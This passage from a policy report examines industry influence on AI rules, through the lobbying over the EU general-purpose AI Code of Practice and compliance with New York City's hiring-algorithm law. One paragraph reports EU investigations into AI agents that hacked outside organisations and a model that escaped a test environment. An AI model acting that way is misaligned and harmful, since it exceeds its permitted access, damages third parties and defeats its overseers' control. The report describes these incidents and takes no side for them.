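Patients' health is deliberately left off the list. *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*, which tests separate questionnaires for three of the eight items, describes implementation outcomes as preconditions for the results people want. A hospital can run a programme faithfully, with happy staff, without making patients any better off.

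The AI safety surveys could have used these distinctions. Practitioners can judge acceptability and feasibility well, since they know what they are willing to do and what their team can manage. They can also judge fidelity once a measure is in use, because they see how it is carried out. But this knowledge doesn't equip them to judge whether the measure prevents accidents, since serious accidents are rare and a practitioner sees very few.

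Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's company releases four models a year and each has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. A new safety check either does nothing or halves that chance. After five years and 20 releases, the probability of a clean record is about 36% if the check does nothing and about 60% if it works, so a clean record is about 1.7 times as likely if the check works. That record may completely convince the engineer, but it should raise an official's confidence that the check works only from 30% to about 42%.

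Even implementation researchers have trouble connecting implementation to results. Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, just over half examined acceptability, 39% examined feasibility, and about the same share examined fidelity. Few tested whether any of these affected people's health. *Blurring the lines* finds little evidence connecting acceptability and feasibility even to whether organisations adopt a measure. If favourable ratings are a doubtful guide to adoption in hospitals, where researchers can check what happened later, they deserve even less weight for an AI rule that no company has tried.

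Claims that a safety measure is carried out as intended also need some care. Hospitals in Colorado reported that surgical safety checklists, which prompt a team to confirm details such as the patient's identity, were standard practice. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to 854 operations in ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short, by different amounts in different surgical specialties. The hospitals may have described their policy honestly, but surgical teams did not always follow it.

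Individual clinicians' reports of their own work can be fairly accurate on average. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* compares these reports with direct measures, including reports from standardised patients, who are actors trained to play a patient and record what the clinician does. In one study, of urinary tract infections, clinicians reported an average of 9.9 actions and the actors reported 10.0. In another, clinicians said they had done 71% of the right things, while the actors' figure was 76%. But averages can hide errors that cancel out, and clinicians in the first study seem to have under-reported essential actions and over-reported less important ones. Medical records were less accurate. In all three studies that scored them this way, their scores were 11 to 16 percentage points below the actors'.

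In a consultation on AI, this is a reason to ask the engineer who ran the last pre-release test what she did and how long it took, rather than ask her company whether it tests its models. Company documents could mislead by describing tests that staff skipped or by omitting tests they ran.

### Measures wrongly called infeasible

Too much pessimism about feasibility can do as much damage as the excessive optimism described above, because it usually ends discussion of a measure. Officials may adopt a measure of doubtful efficacy and revise it later, but they rarely return to one they have ruled out as impossible.

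Customer screening is a possible example. Uuk and colleagues note that financial firms already screen their customers. Banks check identities every day, so the science can hardly be immature, and at least some of the experts who chose "not feasible" probably had another objection in mind, such as cost, privacy or the ease of using false documents. They may also have been thinking of models that anyone can download, where no provider is in a position to screen users. Those objections could be right, but given the finance industry's experience, "not feasible" is a weak answer without a reason, and a follow-up question would have shown which obstacle people meant.

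In 1970, for example, the US Congress required car manufacturers to make 1975 models that emitted 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. Manufacturers asked for a year's delay, saying the technology would not be ready, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused. In 1973 a federal appeals court, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, ordered the agency to reconsider. The agency then granted the delay but set interim limits, and to meet them manufacturers fitted most of their 1975 models with catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases. Converters soon became standard equipment. After further delay, the full limits took effect in the early 1980s.

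The companies therefore had a point about the deadline, and the agency had one about the technology. "Infeasible" can mean that nobody will ever manage it, that nobody can manage it by the proposed date, or that nobody has yet had a reason to try. A law changes only the last, because it gives engineers a budget and suppliers a market. Before there is a law, the companies best placed to know what is possible are also the ones that would have to pay for it. Their engineers can be sincere in saying that something can't be done when nobody has ever asked them to do it.

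One success story doesn't show how often such claims turn out to be wrong. People remember the measures that became routine, while rules that proved impossible tend to be waived or repealed with little notice. Without a count of both, an official has no good base rate for deciding how much to discount an industry's claim.

The official can still ask a company which of the three meanings it intends, and ask it to name an obstacle specific enough for someone else to check.

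## Industry influence: the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Officials who consult the companies a rule would restrict need a way to tell advice from pressure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a useful case because developers took part in the drafting, campaign groups accused them of weakening the text, and the published drafts show what changed.

### How the Code came about

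The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose AI developers only in broad terms. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that legislators added these models late in the negotiations, when there was too little time to develop formal technical standards, so they called for a code of practice to supply the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the act.

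The AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks.

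The Commission also invited model developers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for developers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
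| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May |

Developers met the chairs three weeks before anyone outside saw a draft. Everyone else could take part through the plenary and an earlier written consultation, which drew more than 430 responses.

The chairs had five weeks to collect and consider 354 written submissions on the first draft before publishing the second, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that they might not keep a suggestion they had adopted, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet got to. A change between drafts may therefore mean that someone persuaded the chairs, or only that they had got to that passage.

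### Who signed and what followed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories, as the Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet (2025) reported. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricted innovation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and TechInformed reported that the company criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list.

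The European Commission's list had grown to 28 full signatories by April 2026. By September, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, because eight small organisations had disappeared and one had joined. The page does not explain why the eight were gone. The change matters little for safety, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on both lists and few of the organisations that disappeared could have been building the most powerful models.

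The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He adds that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

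Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some leading developers had received questions about how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover.

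The EU then began investigating incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. Uuk also led the study of 76 experts and 27 measures.

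The same newsletter summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to enforce the Code fully and to build the capacity to check what developers declare, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

### The charge

In April 2025, between the third draft of the Code and the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the Code.

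The first part of the charge concerns access. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of firms invited to the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. At the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool where participants could vote on the questions, and the AI Office would normally take the top ten. According to one participant, the organisations' representatives could not unmute themselves or use a chat function, only react with emojis.

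The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but the groups' sources said it hadn't. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, and they got one after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

Many participants lacked the staff to prepare. Some civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Participants sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had received it. The European Writers Council asked for a list of participants so it could find allies. When no list came, its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

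Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others thought staying would lend it their approval but feared leaving would produce an even weaker text. When critics quit a consultation, the remaining participants look more satisfied than the original group was, just as a survey misses experts who have already left the field.

The groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. A consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several developers. The policy centre's paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

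Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter in June to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Whoever summarises comments decides what a rule's drafters will notice, so the complaint has some force even if the consultants acted honestly.

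### Three provisions, draft by draft

The second part of the charge is that the text moved towards what the companies had asked for. The table traces three provisions through to the final version, which appeared after the investigation.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks that developers must assess | On a list of other risks for "potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that developers must always assess, but discrimination is an example to consider when they look for others |
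| Datasets obtained from other companies | Developers carry out copyright "due diligence" | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Proportionate technical safeguards, and terms of use that forbid infringement |

The first provision, on discrimination, is the clearest case. Google and Microsoft both wrote to member states, in identical wording, that discrimination should move to the optional list. The third draft moved it there. Developers then had to assess discrimination risks only if they could reasonably foresee them and the risks were specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The participant from Article 19 asked, "But what is foreseeable?" and pointed out that developers would decide.

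Moving risks from one list to the other could also narrow outside audits and what developers disclose. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society organisations argued that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had identified. A developer could also choose not to tell companies that build products on its models about optional risks it had not selected.

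The copyright provisions changed in different ways between drafts. The duty on datasets weakened in the third draft and was dropped from the final text. The duty on infringing output also weakened in the third draft, but the final version asks for safeguards that prevent such output, which is at least as demanding as "reasonable efforts". Campaigners who judged the Code by its third draft would have been too pessimistic about the output duty and too optimistic about the dataset duty.

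The third draft also dropped the performance indicators that the second had introduced as example measures of whether signatories were keeping their commitments. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version. The change left outsiders with fewer fixed criteria for judging a company's report.

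### The replies

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He told Euronews that all participants had been able to contribute through "the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, which lists dedicated workshops for developers in addition to the plenary. The Commission argues more convincingly on the same page that the people who must follow a code should help make it workable. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act itself gives developers the leading role and other participants a supporting one. On that reading, the legislators had already decided on unequal access and the AI Office carried out their decision.

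The chairs accepted that the risks on the optional list were serious, but said they had moved discrimination there because other laws would handle these risks better. They cited the AI Act's rules for particular uses of AI, the data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT quotes this explanation and argues that these laws don't cover the risks that come from general-purpose models.

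Some companies thought the process favoured their opponents. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, called the draft overly prescriptive and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

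Companies' views differed, however. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was on the list for the developers' workshops, welcomed several parts of the third draft but still objected to its list of systemic risks, as it had since the first draft. Not all the outsiders were unhappy, either. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had contributed since September 2024, welcomed the openness it had met.

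### What it takes to show capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Companies can also benefit from rules that serve the public. For example, safety rules that make passengers willing to fly benefit both airlines and passengers. As Tran and colleagues note in their study of comments on American AI policy, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013 that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture.

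According to Carpenter, an accuser must say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could dispute, and show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this change and acted to bring it about, and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

The record shows that the discrimination provision moved towards industry's position. The matching wording from Google and Microsoft shows that each wanted this change, but it doesn't prove that they coordinated, since both could have copied a trade association's text.

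It is harder to tell whether leaving discrimination off the compulsory list served the public. If other laws deal with discrimination well, the omission saves effort without harming the public. But discrimination belonged on the list if a biased model passes its bias to thousands of products whose makers can't retrain it. Later events somewhat support the critics. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The chairs were relying partly on those rules, though they could not have known about the delay in March 2025.

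Causation is the weakest part of the argument, because the chairs might have made the change without any lobbying. A fair test would compare the provisions companies complained about with similar ones they didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies asked the chairs to loosen 40 provisions and the chairs loosened 12. If the chairs also loosened 8 of 40 similar provisions that no company had complained about, then about 8 of the 12 changes would probably have happened anyway, and lobbying would explain about 4. Even that estimate might be too high if companies complained mainly where they expected to win.

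Nobody has published a count of the industry requests that succeeded and failed in shaping the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reports requests that succeeded and says little about those that failed. Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's rejection of two chapters suggest that industry did not get everything it wanted. An investigator would need the workshop minutes and all 354 submissions on the first draft to make a fuller count.

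Carpenter and his co-editor, David Moss, also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule would, from weak capture, which only reduces the rule's benefit. Few critics of the Code seem to allege strong capture. For example, staff at Pour Demain and The Future Society publicly questioned the developers' special access in 2025, but both organisations signed the 2026 letter that asked for full enforcement.

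### The value of a signature

Companies had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign the Code. One civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had come to measure success by signatures, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz is a former Commission director and Oueslati works at The Future Society. They write that the Commission gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version near the end of drafting.

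Making concessions to companies to win their signatures can still serve the public. Suppose a strict code would halve the harm from its signatories, which account for 40% of all harm. It would prevent 20% of the total. A looser code that cut signatories' harm by only 30% but attracted companies responsible for 90% of all harm would prevent 27%. On these invented numbers, the chairs should choose the looser code, even though the result would look much like industry capture.

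The sum changes once it includes the AI Act, which binds companies that don't sign. If the act on its own cuts their harm by 25%, the results are:

strict code: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%

looser code: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 25% = 29.5%

The strict code now does better, and with the other numbers unchanged, it does so whenever the act alone would cut non-signatories' harm by more than 14%. Nemitz and Oueslati in effect assume that the figure is high. They argue that the Commission could adopt the Code, or even a more rigorous one, without the companies' signatures, and that it would then become the official measure of compliance. The Commission had less reason to believe this in early 2025, when nobody had yet enforced the act against a general-purpose model and the American government was pressing it to drop the Code.

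Google's signature does not settle the matter. Early in 2025 the company had cast doubt on whether it would take part. It may have signed because the text had improved enough from its point of view, or its doubt may have been a bargaining position.

The final wording may also have made signing easier. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code often asks developers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" and to justify their choice, and wording this general lets companies with different practices agree to the same text.

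### Seventeen interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked at influence more broadly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies affect American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation or to rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. These were the channels they mentioned most often:

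| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Shaping which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research, for example by paying for it |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers' deference to prestigious companies |
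| Media capture | 7 | Influencing press coverage |

The interviews are themselves a small consultation and have the same limits as others. The 17 experts were a selected group, and people who study AI policy are likely to have a view of industry before the interview begins. The counts also show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, which is a poor measure of its effect because less visible channels would come up less often.

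The findings are still useful as a guide to where to look for influence. The Code fits the top two channels. The companies' letters to member states were ordinary advocacy, and the workshop held before the first draft gave developers an early chance to set the agenda. Later drafts build on the first, so influence at that stage may matter more than any later comment, but there is no earlier version to compare the first draft with.

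### What American companies put in writing

Information management closely resembles "information capture", which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in administrative law in 2010. In information capture, regulated parties gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. An agency that must consider every comment, and may have to defend its rule in court, can't easily ignore a thousand pages of engineering analysis, and groups without engineers can't easily respond to it.

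In a November 2026 study of 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, Tran and colleagues looked for signs that companies were flooding agencies with technical material. If they were, their comments should contain more sources than other people's, but they generally contained fewer. At equal length, comments from trade associations had 1.7 times as many citations as business comments, those from government bodies had 2.2 times as many, and those from universities and civil society groups had even more. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Companies also relied mostly on websites and cited research articles 83% less often.

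Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters did, as food companies had done in consultations on public health. Instead, more than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited their own organisation at least once, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. However, 38 commenters (5%) made 55% of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

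The paper's discussion section states that businesses cite their own research most often, but its own figures contradict this. Of the research works that businesses cited, 16% were their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses do stand out for how much of the research they cited from their own staff was in preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. The share was 64%, compared with 39% for universities.

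Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture. They see more risk from a small set of organisations that keep introducing their own evidence than from industry as a whole.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it does not rule out capture. Information capture works partly through volume, and the comparison controls for length, so a company that sent 300 pages would look ordinary if it cited sources at the usual rate for that length. Businesses also filed 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. Trade associations often argue on behalf of businesses, and they cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of firms. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and associations divide the work, in which case counting them separately understates what industry supplies.

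A citation count also doesn't capture information that only a company has. A developer that writes "this test would delay every release by two months" cites nothing, and an agency without its own engineers may have to take its word. The missing citation could be a sign of the advantage Wagner described.

Tran and colleagues stress that AI companies are far stronger elsewhere, such as in the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress. Their study covers the part of the process that leaves a public record. The Code's workshops for developers left no equivalent public record.

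The study also doesn't show which comments changed anything, since many of the 40 proposals never became regulation. Research on other American rules has had mixed results. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later ones with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, do have it. Computer comparisons of large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak associations at best.

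Official replies to comments are an unreliable guide to influence. In the analysis of 854 federal rules mentioned earlier, Alexander Love found that most references to comments came with no change to the rule, and that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency that discusses a company's comment at length may therefore be preparing to reject it. Agencies can also adopt a suggestion from a private meeting without citing anyone.

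### What interested parties can still teach officials

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society. None of these requires officials to stop listening to companies. Tran and colleagues cite a survey answered by 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Companies hold much of the data.

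Officials can start by sorting a company's claims by whether outsiders could check them. Google and Microsoft said that the Code's copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof", meaning that developers would have to show they had obeyed the law, rather than others having to show that they hadn't. An independent copyright lawyer could read the measures and judge whether they would do this. Industry's complaint that the Code would "stifle" innovation is too vague to check, so it should count for very little.

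Officials can partly check what developers say about costs. A developer can exaggerate the price of an outside evaluation, but this is harder if the consultation form asks for staff hours, computing time and the evaluator's invoice, and if officials put the same questions to the evaluator. A company that has already had one model evaluated can also say how long it took, which is better evidence than an estimate for a model it hasn't built.

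Statements against a company's interest deserve the most weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gives a new test a 50% chance of being feasible. Companies would rather avoid the test, so they would admit that it is feasible only 20% of the time when it is, and 1% of the time when it isn't. An admission is therefore 20 times as likely if the test is feasible, and it raises the official's estimate from 50% to 95%. A complaint that the test is infeasible is likely whether the test is feasible (80%) or not (99%), so it lowers the estimate only to about 45%.

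Nemitz and Oueslati recall an interview from early 2025 in which Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. The Code covers Mistral, and a regulated company has reason to blame regulation, so his remark is stronger evidence than the same words from a campaigner would be.

Officials have to work out where a company's interest lies. A large developer that already employs a safety team may welcome a rule requiring an expensive test because it will hurt smaller competitors more. If that developer assured officials that everyone could afford the test, it would be serving its own interest, and officials would learn more by asking a developer with 20 employees.

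## From comments to outcomes: New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, on software that screens job applicants, is old enough to compare critics' warnings with results. That isn't yet possible for the EU Code, which regulators have only just begun to enforce. The city consulted on its rules in 2022 and 2023, critics described how employers could avoid them, and researchers and state auditors have since checked what happened.

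### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the result on its website. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

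Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool sends 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women on to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

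### Two drafts and a final rule

The department published its first draft rules on 23 September 2022 and held a hearing on 4 November. It then postponed enforcement from 1 January to 15 April 2023 and issued a second draft on 23 December 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023). CIO Dive reported that the department held a second hearing in January, made further changes that it attributed to the hearing, adopted the final rule in April and began enforcement on 5 July.

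The most important thing the rules had to settle was which tools the law covered.

| Text | Tools covered |
|---|---|
| Statute, 2021 | Those that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" |
| First draft, September 2022 | Those whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or serves to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors |
| Second draft, December 2022 | The same, without the words "or modify" |
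| Final rule, April 2023 | The same as the second draft |

The department's web page on the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows 19 online comments, two of them near-identical messages from one person. Commenters included software vendors such as Workday, auditing firms, researchers, a hospital system, a human resources association and the New York Civil Liberties Union. The department published further letters in a separate file.

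Employers mostly wanted a narrower or lighter rule. In the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked it to delete the second and third tests, so that the rule would cover only tools that made the decision alone. The Chamber also wanted a looser definition of an independent auditor. NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, asked the department to consider exempting healthcare. It said that waiting ten business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages.

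Others wanted technical fixes. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, found the second draft clearer but asked how much data an auditor would need. Holistic AI, an auditing company, warned that the scoring rate, the measure for tools that give scores, could mislead. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone tested.

Suppose, for example, that half the men score 95 and half score 10, while half the women score 55 and half score 45. The median is 50, so half of each group is above it and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer that interviews only people who score over 90 will interview no women.

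One commenter, Tim, pointed out that nobody audits a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds. The researchers who later studied the law agreed that applicants learn little from an impact ratio unless they can compare it with the bias of human reviewers.

Civil society groups and lawyers for workers wanted wider coverage. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, focused on the audits and asked for professional standards for auditors.

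### The warning

In October 2022 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), which also published the joint letter on the EU Code, told the department that the first draft was narrower than the statute. It listed three ways an employer could keep an influential tool outside the law. If the employer used several tools and gave them equal weight, the law would cover none of them. If it gave them unequal weights, the law would cover only the one with the most weight. The employer could also exempt a tool by giving it exactly the same weight as an interview.

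The group also noted that the wording might cover a tool with 15% of the weight but not one with 40%. The invented cases below apply the wording to that comparison and two other situations.

| How an employer uses a tool's score | Statute | First draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the only factor | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| It counts for 15%, and each of nine other factors counts for less | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
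| It counts for 40%, an interview for 40% and references for 20% | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| It leads a manager to lower a rating but not to reverse a decision | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered |

The second draft widened the gap by dropping "or modify". In January 2023, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) called the change "a loophole that could swallow the law". It predicted that employers would describe a tool's output as a recommendation, which managers would approve automatically or hesitate to contradict. It asked the department to leave "substantially assist" undefined or to cover any tool that was "an important or significant factor" in a decision.

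David Tracey of Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, made a similar prediction the day before. He expected employers to say they weighed many factors and that none predominated. He added that violations might be hard to uncover and even harder to prove.

The department did accept some of the group's other suggestions. The second draft had a stricter definition of an independent auditor, required audits to cover combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, and made employers disclose more about the data. A count of accepted suggestions could have made the consultation look responsive, even though the department had rejected the suggestion that determined how many employers these changes would apply to.

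The department said it wanted a focused definition. Dropping "or modify" helped employers, but that alone doesn't show regulatory capture. A narrow rule is also easier for a small agency to administer.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that employers should have posted. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the documents the students had found.

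| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and employers of warehouse or shop staff may behave differently. The researchers emailed employers to check for documents the students had overlooked, and received 26 replies and two more audit reports.

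Other searches also found few reports. Journalist Matt Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that he had found five companies' results in the law's first months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began looking, one employer had withdrawn a report with two ratios below 0.8. Employers with bad results probably don't publish them, so the published audits are not a representative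 sample of hiring tools.

### Null compliance

The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no evidence that an employer complied but can't call this a violation without knowing whether the law applies to that employer. They therefore did not conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law.

If no audit report can be found on an employer's website, the employer may or may not be breaking the law. It may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have done the audit but kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find.

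If every report comes from a covered employer and the searchers find them all, then:

share of employers with a report = share the law covers × share of covered employers that publish

The students found reports from 14 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, or 5.2%. Many combinations would produce that figure.

| Share of employers the law covers | Share of those that publish |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 100% |
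| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5.2% |

The law might therefore apply to a few employers, nearly all of which comply, or to many, almost none of which do. The 5.2% can't serve as the compliance factor in an effectiveness calculation like the earlier one for an audit rule. It also can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, which was its purpose.

### Scope, enforcement and the statute

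There are three plausible reasons for the small number of reports. They can all be true, and each would need a different remedy.

One is the narrowed definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers they fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Critics had predicted something very close to this. However, the 26 were a small, self-selected group, and some of the 23 may have used no tool at all.

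Some employers stopped using the tools rather than describing them differently. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had dropped them altogether, and one employer in the Cornell study had dropped them for jobs in New York. These employers would not have produced an audit report under any definition of the tools. Applicants gained from the change if human recruiters are fairer than the software, but nobody has compared the two.

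Weak enforcement is the second reason. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

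The department knew about the 32 companies because they had all published audits. The Comptroller's finding therefore concerns the quality of published reports and of the city's checks on them, and can't show why most employers published nothing. The 17 violations were only potential, and a single company may account for several.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants could rarely tell whether a tool had screened them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. The Cornell researchers wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

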